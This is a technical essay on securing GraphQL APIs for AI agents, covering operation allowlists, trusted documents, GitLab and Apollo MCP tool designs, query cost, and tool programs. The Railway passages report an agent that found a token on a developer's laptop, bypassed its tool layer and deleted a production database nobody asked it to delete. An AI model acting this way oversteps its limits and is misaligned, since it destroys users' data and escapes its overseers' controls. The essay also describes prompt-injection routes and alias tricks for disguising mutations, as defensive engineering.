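| `commentCreate` | `issueId`, `body` |
| `issueCreate` | `teamId`, `title`, `description` |
| `issueUpdate` | `id`, `stateId`, `assigneeId` |

The tool would check each request before sending it to Linear:

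```
parse the text
refuse unless it has exactly one operation, a mutation
expand any fragments
refuse unless the mutation has exactly one top-level field
look up that field's real name in the list; refuse if absent
fill in the variables
refuse if any input is not permitted for that mutation
send the request to Linear
```

The first check matters because the GraphQL specification lets a document contain several operations, and a separate value selects which one runs. A tool that looked only at the first operation might approve a comment while Linear ran a deletion. The tool also has to expand fragments, because a fragment could contain `projectDelete`. It must ignore aliases, since a caller can write `commentCreate: projectDelete(...)` to make the deletion look like a comment.

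Checking the names alone would not be enough:

| Request | Names only | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Add one comment | allows it | allows it |
| Delete a project under the alias `commentCreate` | refuses it | refuses it |
| Add 50 comments at once | allows it | refuses it |
| Assign an issue to Bob | allows it | allows it |
| Replace an issue's title | allows it | refuses it |

Limiting each request to one mutation makes each approval easy to understand and prevents partial success within a request. But closing 20 duplicate issues takes 20 calls, and possibly 20 approvals. The developer could allow up to 20 `issueUpdate` fields in one request if they all set the same status, and show the user a list of the affected issues.

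After these checks, the model can choose little beyond which fields to get back, so the developer might as well write the three mutations in advance and let the model supply only the values. Apollo GraphQL's *Connect AI Agents to Your GraphQL API Using MCP* describes a setting for this in Apollo's MCP server, called `explicit`, which allows prepared mutations and blocks any that the agent writes. By default, the server blocks all mutations sent through the general query tool. Lea found that Linear's own server had six tools for creating or updating things and none for deleting them. GitLab uses prepared operations for reads as well as mutations.

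A list in the tool works only if the agent has no other way to reach the service. Linear offers narrow permissions for creating issues and comments, so a token for an agent that only comments can be limited to that. But an agent that changes an issue's status needs the general `write` permission, which covers the user's whole account. If that agent can also run commands on the user's laptop and finds the token in a file, it can bypass the MCP server and send Linear any mutation the token permits. Block tells its developers to keep tokens in the operating system's credential store and never in plain text.

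An agent did something like this to a customer of Railway, a hosting company. The agent found a long-lived token on a developer's machine and used it to delete a production database, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent called a GraphQL mutation named `volumeDelete`, which took effect immediately, although the same action on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to the API. It was also reviewing how finely customers can restrict their tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

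## Approved queries as agent tools at GitLab and Apollo

A strict allowlist like the one proposed for Linear leaves the model little to write. A company can restrict the model further by storing whole GraphQL requests on the list, so that callers supply only the values. Web developers already do this for their own sites and phone apps, and call the stored requests trusted documents. GitLab and Apollo now do the same for agents by turning each stored query or mutation into a narrow typed tool.

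### Calling a query by its identifier

A company's developers write all the queries that its own app sends, so they can register every query before they release the app. *Going to Production*, a guide to GraphQL.js, the JavaScript version of GraphQL, describes the steps. When developers build a new version of the app, a script extracts each query and mutation from the code and computes its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The script saves the text under that hash in a store that the server can read.

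Without trusted documents, the shop's app would send the full text of its query for unshipped orders:

```
{
  "query": "query Unshipped($limit: Int!) { orders(status: UNSHIPPED,
     sort: OLDEST, first: $limit) { id customer { city } } }",
  "variables": { "limit": 20 }
}
```

With them, it sends only the hash, shortened here, and the variables:

```
{
  "documentId": "sha256:7c1e40...",
  "variables": { "limit": 20 }
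}
```

The server looks up the hash and runs the matching query text. It refuses any request whose hash is missing or not in the store. An outsider can no longer request a million comments, or try an old field that the developers forgot to protect, unless a registered query already does so.

The hash is about 64 bytes, while a query's full text can be tens of kilobytes. The store also shows developers which fields their apps still use, so they can tell whether removing one will break anything.

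The main drawback of approved queries is that they complicate releases. The GraphQL Foundation's *Trusted documents (allowlist)* recommends that a build should fail if any of the app's queries is missing from the store, because users would otherwise receive an app whose requests the server refuses. The app and the server also have to format each query identically, since one extra space changes the hash. A company has to keep an old version's queries registered for as long as it supports that version, which at Facebook was at least two years.

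### Automatic persisted queries

A similar-looking feature, automatic persisted queries, gives no such protection. The app again sends a hash instead of the query text. If the server has no query stored for that hash, the app sends the full text, and the server runs it and stores it for next time. This saves bandwidth, but anyone can add a query to the server's store by sending it once.

The names make the two features easy to confuse, because many products call trusted documents "persisted queries" too. Apollo's router has four settings for them, which Apollo GraphQL's *Safelisting with Persisted Queries* lists in order of strictness:

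| Setting | Unregistered query | Registered query sent as full text |
|---|---|---|
| Allow operation IDs | runs | runs |
| Audit mode | runs, and the router logs it | runs |
| Safelisting | refused | runs |
| Safelisting with IDs only | refused | refused |

An operator who only turns on persisted queries gets the first setting, which blocks no queries. The last two settings work only if the operator also turns off automatic persisted queries. Apollo advises starting with audit mode, so that the log shows any queries developers forgot to register.

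### What a registered query leaves open

The list fixes the text of a query but not its variables, so a caller can still change the limit in the example above from 20 to a huge number. The GraphQL Foundation's *Trusted documents* gives the example of an attacker who sends `{"first": 999999999}`, and advises developers to write as much as possible into the query itself. If the shop's app always shows 20 orders, the query should contain `first: 20` and no variable. Complex filters need the same caution.

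Permission checks remain necessary for the same reason. In the earlier example of a site for security reports, the developers left `User.reports` unprotected because only the account page used it. That page's query might be:

```
query AccountPage($name: String!) {
  user(name: $name) {
    reports { title }
  }
}
```

A stranger can copy the query's hash from the app's traffic, put in somebody else's name and read that person's reports. The query looks harmless in a review because the app always fills in the name of the logged-in user. An allowlist would not have fixed the payment flaw that Salt Labs found either, since the attackers used the app's own mutation with a different account number.

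Trusted documents also don't suit a public API like GitHub's, since the operator usually can't make outside programmers register their queries first. A company that writes its own agent's tools can use trusted documents more easily, because it decides which queries the agent can make.

### One comment through GitLab's agent tools

GitLab's MCP server originally offered REST endpoints as tools. GitLab's *MCP GraphQL Integration* describes a second kind, in which each tool runs a GraphQL operation that GitLab's developers have stored in a file. The file for adding a comment, which GitLab calls a note, contains a mutation like this one, shortened here:

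```
mutation createNote($input: CreateNoteInput!) {
  createNote(input: $input) {
    note { id body url }
    errors
  }
}
```

The model never sees this text. It sees a tool with a description and typed parameters, and to comment on an issue it might send:

```
{
  "url": "https://gitlab.example.com/shop/web/-/work_items/12",
  "body": "The fix will be in the next release."
}
```

The call then goes through these steps:

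1. The server checks that the request comes from a known user.
2. It checks the arguments against their declared types, including a maximum length for the comment, and refuses any argument it doesn't recognise.
3. The tool's code finds the issue from its web address and puts the issue's internal identifier in the mutation's input.
4. The server runs the stored mutation through GitLab's ordinary GraphQL engine, with the user's identity and access token attached.
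5. The engine checks the user's permissions and adds the comment.
6. The tool returns the new comment to the agent, or an error.

In the third step, the tool gets an identifier that the mutation needs but the web address doesn't contain. A model writing its own GraphQL would need an extra query to get it. The tool also rejects comments that contain quick actions, which are commands that GitLab users can type in a comment. For example, `/close` on a line of its own closes the issue. Without this check, an agent with permission only to comment could also close issues. The allowlist suggested for Linear checks which inputs the model sets but not what they contain, so it would miss a command in the comment text if Linear had a similar feature.

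The last step matters because GitLab's mutations return problems, such as an empty title, in an `errors` field inside the normal data, so a failed call can look like a success. The tool checks both this field and GraphQL's own error list, and returns a failure to the agent if either contains anything.

### Checks when GitLab builds its software

GitLab tests the stored operations against its schema every time it builds the software. If a developer renames a field that a tool uses, the build fails, so the developer finds out before any agent does. A separate check flags operations written directly into the program code, where the test would miss them. The test doesn't cover the extra fields that some tools fetch in GitLab's paid edition, so developers have to write another test that runs those tools in that edition.

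Developers also have to test for the 1 + 20 pattern in any tool that returns a list. The test counts database queries, adds more records and counts again. GitLab's code can often load related records together, but checking the user's permission for each one may still take separate queries.

### Existing permission checks, with an agent's token

These tools use the permission checks that GitLab's developers had already attached to types and mutations, and GitLab wrote no new rules for them. An agent therefore can't read a confidential issue that its user can't read. The checks have had serious gaps, including one that let read-only tokens make changes, and a similar gap in a mutation would affect the tool that uses it. But an outsider who controls the agent can exploit such a gap only through operations that GitLab has stored.

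Users can narrow an agent's access further with a fine-grained token, which permits only certain actions. The GraphQL engine checks the token against every type and mutation that the operation reaches. If the developers haven't specified which permission a type requires, the engine refuses access. The omission therefore breaks the tool, which someone will probably report, rather than leaking data unnoticed.

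Refusals can still mislead the agent. If the engine hides the main object in a query, the tool would normally report "not found". GitLab added code that reports the missing permission instead, unless the user isn't supposed to know that the project exists. If the engine hides nested objects, the tool still reports success, so an agent that counts the items in a shortened list may give its user a number that is too low.

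### Why GitLab rejected a general GraphQL tool

GitLab considered a tool that would accept any GraphQL query, as Block's two tools for Linear do, but decided against it. The design document gives four reasons: clients could run unauthorised queries, the tool couldn't enforce required fields, there would be no limit on query complexity, and agents couldn't find out which operations were available.

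The first three are weaker than they look because, in GitLab's sketch, the general tool passes queries to the same engine as the stored operations. That engine checks permissions, requires mandatory arguments and applies GitLab's usual complexity limit, which is 200 by default according to the same document. The fourth is partly right, since a model can discover operations through introspection but uses context to do so.

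A better argument against a general tool appears elsewhere in the document. Administrators can set rules about which tools agents may use in a particular project or group, so each tool's definition specifies which parameter identifies the project. With a general tool, the project could be anywhere in the query, under an alias or in a fragment, and one query could involve several projects, so GitLab would have to analyse every query to apply the rules. The ban on quick actions would be just as awkward to enforce.

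GitLab also decided against generating a tool for every operation in its schema, at least for now. Doing so would have saved work, but it would have exposed every mutation to agents, with generic descriptions. Each tool can currently perform only one mutation per call, which avoids the partly completed requests that Linear's API allows. GitLab lists support for several mutations as a possible addition.

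### Query files as tools in Apollo's server

GitLab built its tools into its own product, while Apollo's MCP server is a separate program that a company can place in front of any GraphQL service. Apollo's approach also needs less code. According to Apollo GraphQL's *Define MCP Tools*, the server automatically turns each stored operation into a tool. The operations can come from files, a shared collection in Apollo's online editor, or the list of trusted documents that a company already keeps for its apps.

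The shop could save this file:

```
# Orders not yet shipped, oldest first, with customer city.
query ListUnshippedOrders($limit: Int! = 20) {
  orders(status: UNSHIPPED, sort: OLDEST, first: $limit) {
    id
    customer { city }
  }
}
```

The server uses the query's name as the tool's name, the comment as its description, and the variables as its parameters, so `limit` becomes an optional whole number with a default of 20. When the model calls the tool, the server sends the stored query to the GraphQL service with the model's value for `limit`.

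This is almost the same as the hand-written `list_unshipped_orders` tool, except that the hand-written tool also had a maximum of 100, which GraphQL's `Int` type can't express. Apollo's server leaves enforcement of even the declared types to the GraphQL service behind it, so in the tool definition they only guide the model. To enforce a maximum, the shop therefore needs a limit in its resolver or a fixed number in the query.

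Apollo's server doesn't check stored operations against the schema either. Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* explains that the server checks only the syntax, so a query with a misspelled field can become a tool and then fail each time an agent calls it. This contradicts Lawrence (2026), who describes every operation as type-checked before it runs in *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, Apollo's published audit of its own product. A company can run a check like GitLab's before it publishes a file, but has to set this up itself.

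If a developer tests a query in the online editor with product number 1234 and saves it to a shared collection without clearing the value, the tool will look up product 1234 whatever product number the model sends. Developers can also use this behavior to keep a value constant on purpose.

Lawrence also points out that an edit to a collection reaches agents within about a minute, with no approval step or comparison with the previous version. Anyone who can edit the collection can therefore change what a tool does. In GitLab's system, a change to an operation must go through the company's normal software release. Apollo's customers can get a similar safeguard by keeping operations in files and requiring a review before changes, but the server loads whatever is in the folder.

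### Letting the model explore

Apollo's server also has four optional tools for models that need to go beyond the stored operations. `introspect` shows part of the schema, starting from a type the model names. `search` finds types and fields by keyword, which can take fewer calls in a large schema. `validate` checks a query against the schema without running it, and `execute` runs a query the model has written. All four are off by default, and the model can execute a query without validating it first.

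For mutations, `explicit` is one of three settings:

| Setting | Stored mutations | Mutations the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| `none` (the default) | not offered as tools | refused |
| `explicit` | offered as tools | refused |
| `all` | offered as tools | accepted if `execute` is on |

Apollo GraphQL suggests combining `explicit` with `search` and `execute`, so that an agent can read freely but change data only through stored mutations. This is much like the safer version of Block's design. *Exercise 3* in Apollo's training course is more cautious and recommends turning `execute` off so that the model can't run arbitrary queries.

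In `explicit` mode, as Lawrence notes, a person approves a mutation when committing the file, not when the agent calls it. If a prompt injection causes an agent to call a stored mutation with harmful values, Apollo's server will forward the call. A company that wants a person to confirm each refund has to set that up in the agent program, as goose does with "Ask Before".

The agent might also bypass the MCP server, like the agent that found a token and deleted a Railway customer's database. Safelisting on Apollo's router can help because it applies to every request the router receives. Apollo GraphQL's *Exercise 2* demonstrates this with a short query that isn't on the list of trusted documents. The router accepts the query from `execute` when persisted queries are on without safelisting, but rejects it once safelisting is on. It would also reject the query if an agent sent it directly with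 a stolen token, though this protection only works if the agent can't reach the services behind the router.

With safelisting, though, `execute` can't run new queries, so it doesn't suit free exploration. The safelist may also contain every operation that the company's apps use, including mutations meant to run when an employee presses a button. If the MCP server takes its tools from that list, agents may get some of these mutations too. Apollo recommends giving agents a reduced version of the schema with its own list of operations.

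Permission checks are harder for a separate server like Apollo's than for GitLab's tools, which run inside the application and already have the user's identity. By default, Apollo's server forwards the user's token to the GraphQL service so it can apply their permissions. The MCP specification forbids this because the user's login system issued the token for one server, but a different server is accepting it. An operator can turn forwarding off and give the MCP server its own credentials, but then the GraphQL service can't distinguish between users. Apollo plans to support exchanging the user's token for a new one.

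On 7 October 2026, Apollo GraphQL (2026) announced GraphOS Agent Services, a commercial product to govern how AI agents reach a company's APIs and other systems. Apollo GraphQL's *Agentic AI* presents it as a single entry point for all of a company's agents, with identity, access controls and auditing. The product page, which is the vendor's own account, quotes a principal architect at American Airlines who calls the airline's GraphQL layer the foundation for its agents, but it reports no tests of the controls.

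### Is this just REST again?

With trusted documents, a caller sends an identifier and some values and gets back a fixed set of fields, as with a REST endpoint. A company that allows only approved queries therefore seems to have given up the benefit it adopted GraphQL for. Building on this similarity, Badurina and Quast of The Guild proposed offering the same approved operations as REST endpoints and as MCP tools in *Changing the Game for Trusted Documents*, a talk for the GraphQL Foundation's 2026 conference.

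The objection is correct for the agent. An agent with 30 approved queries can't run any others, and it doesn't benefit from GraphQL's flexibility because it never writes its own queries.

But the people who make the tools still benefit. Suppose the shop wants postcodes in its list of unshipped orders, or a second tool that lists them by customer. With hand-written endpoints, a developer changes the server's code and releases a new version. With Apollo's server, the developer adds a field to a text file or writes a new file. Chu (2025), announcing version 1.0 of the server for Apollo, said that a saved query becomes a tool instantly. ChilliCream's *From GraphQL to MCP in Two Lines* (2026) similarly says that companies using its product can publish a new set of tools without redeploying the server.

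The permission checks that the shop's developers have already attached to orders and customers also apply to the new tool, so the person who writes the query may not need access to the server's code.

GitLab gets less of this benefit than Apollo's customers do. Its developers still write two small Ruby classes for each tool and add it to a central list, with a target of under 50 lines of code, but they can add checks that a query file can't express, such as the one for quick actions.

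The advantage is also limited by the schema, because a new query can only combine fields that already exist. If a manager wants the number of late orders in each city and the schema has no field for it, someone has to write a resolver first. A developer with SQL access could write that query straight away and save it as a view. Approved GraphQL queries are therefore most useful where a company already has a broad schema with working permission checks. A company without one would have to build it first, and for a handful of tools it would be quicker to write ordinary endpoints.

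### Queries that an agent drafts and a person approves

A fixed list can still include queries written by a model, as long as the model writes them before the list is final. At its first meeting, the GraphQL Foundation's working group on AI distinguished models that write queries for developers to add to their code from models that compose queries live through MCP. According to the GraphQL Foundation's *Recap First GraphQL AI Working Group Meeting* (2025), several participants had found that models struggle to navigate large schemas and construct queries for them. Models have improved since then, but a mistake in a draft query still does less harm than one in a live request.

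WunderGraph's *Don't Let AI Agents Improvise Against Production GraphQL* describes a workflow in which an agent explores the schema in a development environment and tries queries until one works. A developer saves that query as a named operation, which goes through the same review as any other code. The reviewers ask which fields it exposes, what permissions it needs, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether a person should confirm each use. The production system then offers agents only the approved operations.

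Suppose a manager at the shop asks whether the oldest unshipped orders come from the same few cities. In development, the agent might settle on this query:

```
query {
  orders(status: UNSHIPPED, sort: OLDEST, first: 500) {
    id
    createdAt
    customer { name email city }
  }
}
```

The reviewer sees that the question doesn't require names or email addresses, and that 500 orders are more than the agent needs. The approved version might be:

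```
# The 100 oldest unshipped orders, with each customer's city.
# Does not include later orders.
query OldestUnshippedOrders {
  orders(status: UNSHIPPED, sort: OLDEST, first: 100) {
    id
    createdAt
    customer { city }
  }
}
```

This version has no variables, so a later prompt injection can't make it return anything else. The reviewer also approves the comment, because the model will rely on it. If the agent drafted the comment and nobody read it, a misleading description could lead every later agent to use the tool wrongly.

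Approving a query once takes far less effort than approving every call, and the reviewer has time to run the query on test data, compare the result with a known answer and ask a colleague who knows the database.

The weak point is the development environment. WunderGraph has the agent try its queries on real data, which helps it notice that a field is usually empty or that a status doesn't mean what it expected. But if the data includes customers' messages, the agent may read a planted instruction while it has its widest access. Supabase's advice to use an anonymised copy applies here too, as long as the copy replaces any text that outsiders wrote.

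Approved queries need the same care as other software. ChilliCream's *MCP* describes a system that checks each set of tools when a developer uploads it, gives it a version number, and lets the developer publish it to a test environment before production. If a tool is wrong, the developer republishes the previous version.

The practice is slower than giving an agent `execute`, since the manager's first question has to wait for a review. The shop could shorten the wait by letting an analyst run the draft query once and read the answer critically while a colleague reviews the query for regular use. It could also record the questions its agents fail to answer and have an agent draft queries for the most common ones each week. Questions that come up only once would still go to the analyst.

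## How agents differ from earlier API clients

Approved queries work for a web app because its developers finish writing them before release. An agent with a general query tool writes its queries during the task, and it differs from an app in other ways that affect the older defences:

| | A company's own app | An agent with a query tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time of writing the query | before release | during the task |
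| Influences on the query | the developers' decisions | the user's question and any text the agent has read |
| Effect of an unneeded field | uses some bandwidth | takes up context for the rest of the task |
| Response to an error | runs code that a developer wrote in advance | the model reads the message and tries something else |

Public services such as GitHub have always had callers who write unexpected queries, so agents bring the greatest change to internal APIs, whose operators used to know every client.

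### Thirteen queries for one question

An app that shows unshipped orders sends the same query each time. An agent usually has to find out where the data is first. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each combined data from two databases. The model tried every task twice, and about half of the 44 attempts produced a correct answer. The researchers labelled each step by hand, then repeated the experiment with a hint in the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information:

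| Average per attempt | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring particular columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Trying part of the query | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Trying the whole query | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All SQL queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

Only about one query in ten was an attempt at the full answer. The hints cut the total by 18%, which supports Microsoft's advice to describe every field.

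Agents can also work in parallel. In a second experiment, the team had small models attempt each question in the BIRD benchmark up to 50 times independently, and a model chose among the answers. Making more attempts, in parallel or in sequence, raised the success rate by 14% to 70%. Often fewer than 10–20% of the steps in the attempts' query plans were distinct, so a database could save work by sharing results between attempts. Sharing would help less with a single agent exploring an unfamiliar database. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) points out that each small exploratory query may touch a new table or column, a pattern that database engines weren't built for.

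A load estimate like GitHub's still works here, because it depends on the query and the schema, not on who wrote the query. But a limit on each query no longer limits the total load from a question. Fifty attempts at 900 points each would all pass a 1,000-point limit but use 45,000 points in total. The operator also needs an allowance over time, as GitHub and Shopify have, that is large enough for an agent to finish its 13 queries.

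An operator also can't trust its own agent the way it trusts its own app. If the shop's app always requests 20 orders, the shop may never have set a maximum. An agent with the same login might request 20,000 because a customer's message told it to, which is an example of prompt injection. The shop therefore needs the limits that a public API applies to strangers, even though it built the agent and knows which employee is using it.

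### The price of an unneeded field

In *GraphQL Comeback Because of AI?*, Schmidt (2026) argues that unneeded fields take up context, and that this is a strong reason to use GraphQL for agents. Pan makes the same argument in tianpan.co's *GraphQL Finally Found Its Client, and It Isn't Human* and adds that teams have cut their token use by 70–80% by putting GraphQL in front of their REST tools. This figure is best treated as unverified, because Pan attributes it to unnamed practitioners and doesn't explain how they measured it or which tasks and models they used. The only support Pan gives is a remark that the figure "matches intuition" and a link to a Medium post with the same percentages in its title.

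Such a percentage also depends on how wasteful the old tool was. Suppose a customer record has 40 fields of about 10 tokens each:

| Fields the agent needs | Tokens if it selects only those | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | 75% |
| 30 | 300 | 25% |

The model has to learn the schema before it can select fields. If learning the schema takes 5,000 tokens and the agent needs 10 fields from each record, the agent has to read 17 records before GraphQL saves any tokens.

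Pan expects a single GraphQL schema to replace a long list of tool definitions and so save context. GraphQL vendors are less optimistic about large schemas. Apollo GraphQL warned in September 2025 that they take up space in a model's context, and Grafbase's *Solving context explosion in GraphQL MCP servers* explains that providing a schema uses more context as the API grows. Both companies offer tools that let the model search the schema instead of loading all of it.

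REST tools can save context in the same ways. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) presents a format for describing REST tools in which a developer specifies which parts of a response to keep. The developer can also let the model apply its own filter when it calls the tool. One search tool in the format's public library cuts each result from about 2 KB to 200 bytes without using GraphQL.

To save space on definitions, Dunkel's system gives the model only two tools, one to search the library and one to run what it finds. Dunkel calculates that this reduces the definitions of 1,833 tools from about 142,000 tokens to 1,000, not counting the tokens that each search and call uses. Atlassian's *MCP Compression* reports savings of 70–97% on tool descriptions from a program that sits in front of an existing MCP server. Dunkel and Atlassian are describing their own products, but their methods show that a company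 can save much of this context without building a GraphQL service.

### Does GraphQL suit agents better than people?

Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers, had given up on GraphQL as too slow, too complicated and too easy to get wrong on security. Besides saving tokens, Schmidt now gives these reasons to reconsider it for agents:

- The schema is part of the service, whereas a REST API's documentation may be out of date.
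- An agent can find a user's teammates with one query instead of a chain of requests.
- Developers can set permissions for individual fields.
- An error identifies the field that failed and can include the reason, such as a lack of access to team 7. A REST service may return only "400 Bad Request" and a web page that the model has to interpret.

Schmidt still finds REST better for caching, file uploads and streaming, and easier to run because nobody has to tune a query-cost limit. The article reports no test of GraphQL with agents, though Schmidt would probably try one next.

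The argument about permissions is the weakest. Schmidt admits that people find field-level checks hard to get right, but expects AI to write them correctly. The leaks from AI-built apps on Supabase are a good reason to review such checks carefully. Field-level permissions also don't require GraphQL's query language, since Microsoft's server applies them to its typed tools.

Pan has an explanation for GraphQL's limited success with human teams. Most internal APIs serve two or three known apps, and a well-designed REST endpoint is enough for them. An agent really does need different data for each task, so it benefits more from composing its own requests. But Pan thinks GraphQL's old weaknesses become worse with agents:

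- A model doesn't know which queries are expensive. It may nest orders inside customers inside orders simply because the schema allows it.
- With known apps, people have used and checked most of the paths through the data. An agent may take an untested path on its first day and find one that lacks a permission check.
- An allowlist would solve both problems, but it prevents the agent from composing queries while it works.

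Pan therefore recommends letting agents draft queries during development and running only approved ones in production. Pan says teams that skipped this step are now writing incident reviews, but names none of them.

Heavy computation is the easier of the two problems to solve, since a server can refuse a demanding query before running it. Untested query paths are a bigger problem for a company whose permission checks are scattered among its resolvers. It needs to find where checks are missing before it gives an agent a query tool. GitLab instead attaches its checks to each type.

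Some of the most enthusiastic arguments for GraphQL come from companies that sell related products. In *GraphQL Is the API Layer AI Agents Actually Need*, Neuse, chief executive of the GraphQL software company WunderGraph, argues that an agent has to scan a REST API as a flat list of perhaps thousands of endpoints. With a GraphQL schema, the agent can start from a type such as `User` and follow the relations to orders and shipping. It can then collect data from five services in one query without knowing which team runs each. Neuse warns that this works only if the schema has clear names and follows the users' needs, and promotes a WunderGraph product for designing such a schema.

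Vendia (2025), which sells help with data modelling for MCP, presents GraphQL as a midpoint between the limits of fixed REST endpoints and the risks of unrestricted SQL. This is a fair description of the three interfaces, but neither Vendia nor WunderGraph reports testing how well agents use them. WunderGraph's advice for production is more cautious than Neuse's article, since it would let agents run only approved operations.

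### From 600 operations to 51 tools

Neuse compares GraphQL with a REST API that offers every endpoint to the agent as a separate tool. Few companies do this. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (*From REST to MCP*, 2026) studied 116 official MCP servers from a catalogue dated July 2025. Of the servers they could analyse, 88.6% used the company's REST API for some or all of their tools. For 42 servers, they could also compare the tools with a machine-readable description of the whole API. Three researchers matched tools to API operations by hand for ten servers, tested a language model against their results, and then used it to match the rest.

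The median server offered 19% of its API's operations. GitHub's REST API, the study's opening example, has more than 600 operations, but its MCP server has 51 tools. The true ratio is probably lower, because the researchers later counted 1,114 operations in GitHub's API description. Slack's API had more than 200 methods, but its server had only 8 tools. Servers for small APIs, with up to 25 operations, offered a median of 68%, while servers for APIs with more than 300 offered 6%.

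The developers chose some kinds of operation more often than others. These counts follow from the study's totals and percentages:

| Type of operation | In the APIs | Available to agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 3,418 | 663 | 19% |
| Create or change | 2,679 | 293 | 11% |
| Delete | 867 | 57 | 7% |

Operations for managing logins, permissions and settings were also rare. However, the study classified operations by HTTP verb, which doesn't always match what the operation does. Dunkel gives the example of a GET request that resets a cache, and a POST request can delete data.

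The developers shortened the list but rarely changed the operations. Nearly 90% of the tools in the comparison matched exactly one REST operation, so the agent still has to plan the sequence of calls and carry identifiers from one to the next. Schmidt's complaint about chains of requests therefore applies to many real servers, but Neuse's complaint about thousands of tools does not. The study didn't measure how well agents performed with these tools, so it doesn't rule out that the developers omitted operations agents need.

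SpecterOps, a security company, went further than selecting endpoints. Its product BloodHound maps how an attacker could move through an organisation's accounts and permissions. Pomeroy (2026), in *Designing an MCP Server for AI Agents*, recounts that the team planned to turn the REST API into tools but found that agents couldn't tell which tool to use. It removed and combined tools until only a couple of simple calls were left. These worked well on test data, but only for the task they were built for.

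The team then watched agents investigate security problems and added tools where the agents struggled. For example, agents were guessing the format of links to BloodHound's web pages, so the team wrote a tool that produces the links. It also added tools for common questions, such as who controls an account or whether a path connects two objects.

Agents can still write queries in Cypher, BloodHound's graph query language, but the tool for this is read-only, has limits, and comes with instructions to try the other tools first. Pomeroy found that models that can write graph queries tend to do so even for simple questions. The finished server has more code than a plain copy of the API would need. Pomeroy gives no success rates, so the account is better evidence of where agents got stuck than of how much the new tools helped.

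### Retries and tool programs

An agent can often recover from an error that would stop an ordinary program. If a query fails because a field is called `city` and not `town`, the agent can use the error message to correct the query within seconds. Retrying a read is harmless, apart from the extra load. But if an agent is sending 12 emails, gets an error on the seventh and starts again from the first, six customers receive the email twice.

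Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Endpoints*, propose an interface that handles such retries. The agent sends the service a short program, which they call a tool program, instead of making one call at a time. Simplified for the shop, it might be:

```
orders = CALL(list_unshipped_orders, {limit: 20}, READ)
for each order in orders:
    if order.days_late > 14:
        CALL(send_apology, {order: order.id}, WRITE)
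```

GraphQL has no equivalent of this loop and condition. A query could return the 20 orders, but the agent would have to pick out the late ones and then send the mutations itself. The `READ` and `WRITE` labels declare whether each call changes anything, and the server checks them against its own list.

The server compiles the program and runs it in a sandbox, where it can only call permitted operations. If the program fails, the server tries to repair it and runs it again from the start. The new run repeats the reads, but for writes that were already completed, the server returns the results it recorded the first time. Suppose the program sent seven of 12 emails before it crashed. The server returns the recorded results for those seven instead of resending them, then sends the remaining five. If the repair changed the content or order of emails that had already been sent, the server abandons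 the program and returns to single calls.

This protection can fail if the email service sends a message but its confirmation gets lost, because the server may then have no record of a completed write. Many services solve this with an idempotency key, a unique code for each request that lets them recognise a repeat. The system can use these keys where they exist.

Programs also save time, because the model doesn't have to choose each call separately. The researchers estimate the saving as:

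```
(calls − 1) × (network delay + model's decision time)
    − time to prepare the program
```

For example, if the network delay is 0.3 seconds, a decision takes 1.2 seconds and preparation takes 12 seconds, a program with 20 calls saves 19 × 1.5 − 12 = 16.5 seconds compared with single calls. A program with five calls takes 6 seconds longer, so the system would choose single calls.

The team tested the system, ToolPro, on three open-source applications, with the agent in Beijing and the server usually in Sydney. It compared ToolPro with an agent making one call at a time. Some of the tests used more realistic tasks with branches and several writes:

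| | Single calls | ToolPro |
|---|---|---|
| Three complex tasks: average time | 30.2 s | 17.9 s |
| Three complex tasks: accuracy | 60% | 93% |
| Task across several services: time | 52.7 s | 24.5 s |
| Task across several services: accuracy | 20% | 80% |

On the last task, ToolPro also cut the data the agent sent by 96.1%, mostly because the agent no longer sent the tool definitions and earlier results to the model at every step. The time savings depend partly on network delay. In a separate test against a more efficient version of single calls, programs were slightly slower at delays of up to 100 milliseconds and clearly faster at one second or more.

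The accuracy figures probably come from few runs, since a related test of the three complex tasks used only 15. The researchers also didn't compare ToolPro with GraphQL, which might have matched it on tasks that only read data.

A tool program is harder to approve than a single mutation. The person approving the example above sees one line that sends an apology, but can't tell whether it will run twice or 20 times. The shop could run the reads first and show the list of customers before it allows any writes. The retry protection ensures each email goes out only once, but doesn't check whether the customer should receive it.

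### Actions that can't be undone

The comparison with GraphQL and REST is weakest for operations that change data. The older debate was mostly about reading data. Facebook wanted to load a news feed in fewer requests, and GitHub's node limit keeps it from having to return too much. Both styles have always supported changes, but in an ordinary app a person decides to delete something and presses a button, or writes a script that deletes it under known conditions.

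Agents increasingly use tools that make changes. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and used downloads to estimate their popularity. Tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, though they make up only 36% of the published tools. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Downloads measure what people install rather than what their agents do, and about 90% of the downloads were for software development, so the figures may not reflect agents in other kinds of business.

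Much of the growth came from general tools that control a browser or a whole computer. An agent with a browser can press any button its user could press, so choosing API operations carefully doesn't restrict it.

The deletion at Railway shows how little the older defences help with a harmful change. The customer was PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The OECD also reports that the backups were deleted, but Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that they only appeared to be gone.

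Nobody had asked the agent to delete the database. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deletion would help. It then called `volumeDelete`, a mutation that does one thing and takes one parameter:

| Defence | Effect on this deletion |
|---|---|
| Query cost limit | allows it, because it involves one object |
| Typed parameters | allow it, because the identifier is valid |
| Permission check | allows it, because the token covered the whole account |
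| Approved operations | stop it only if deletion isn't on the list and the agent can't go around the list |
| 48-hour delay | leaves time to undo it |

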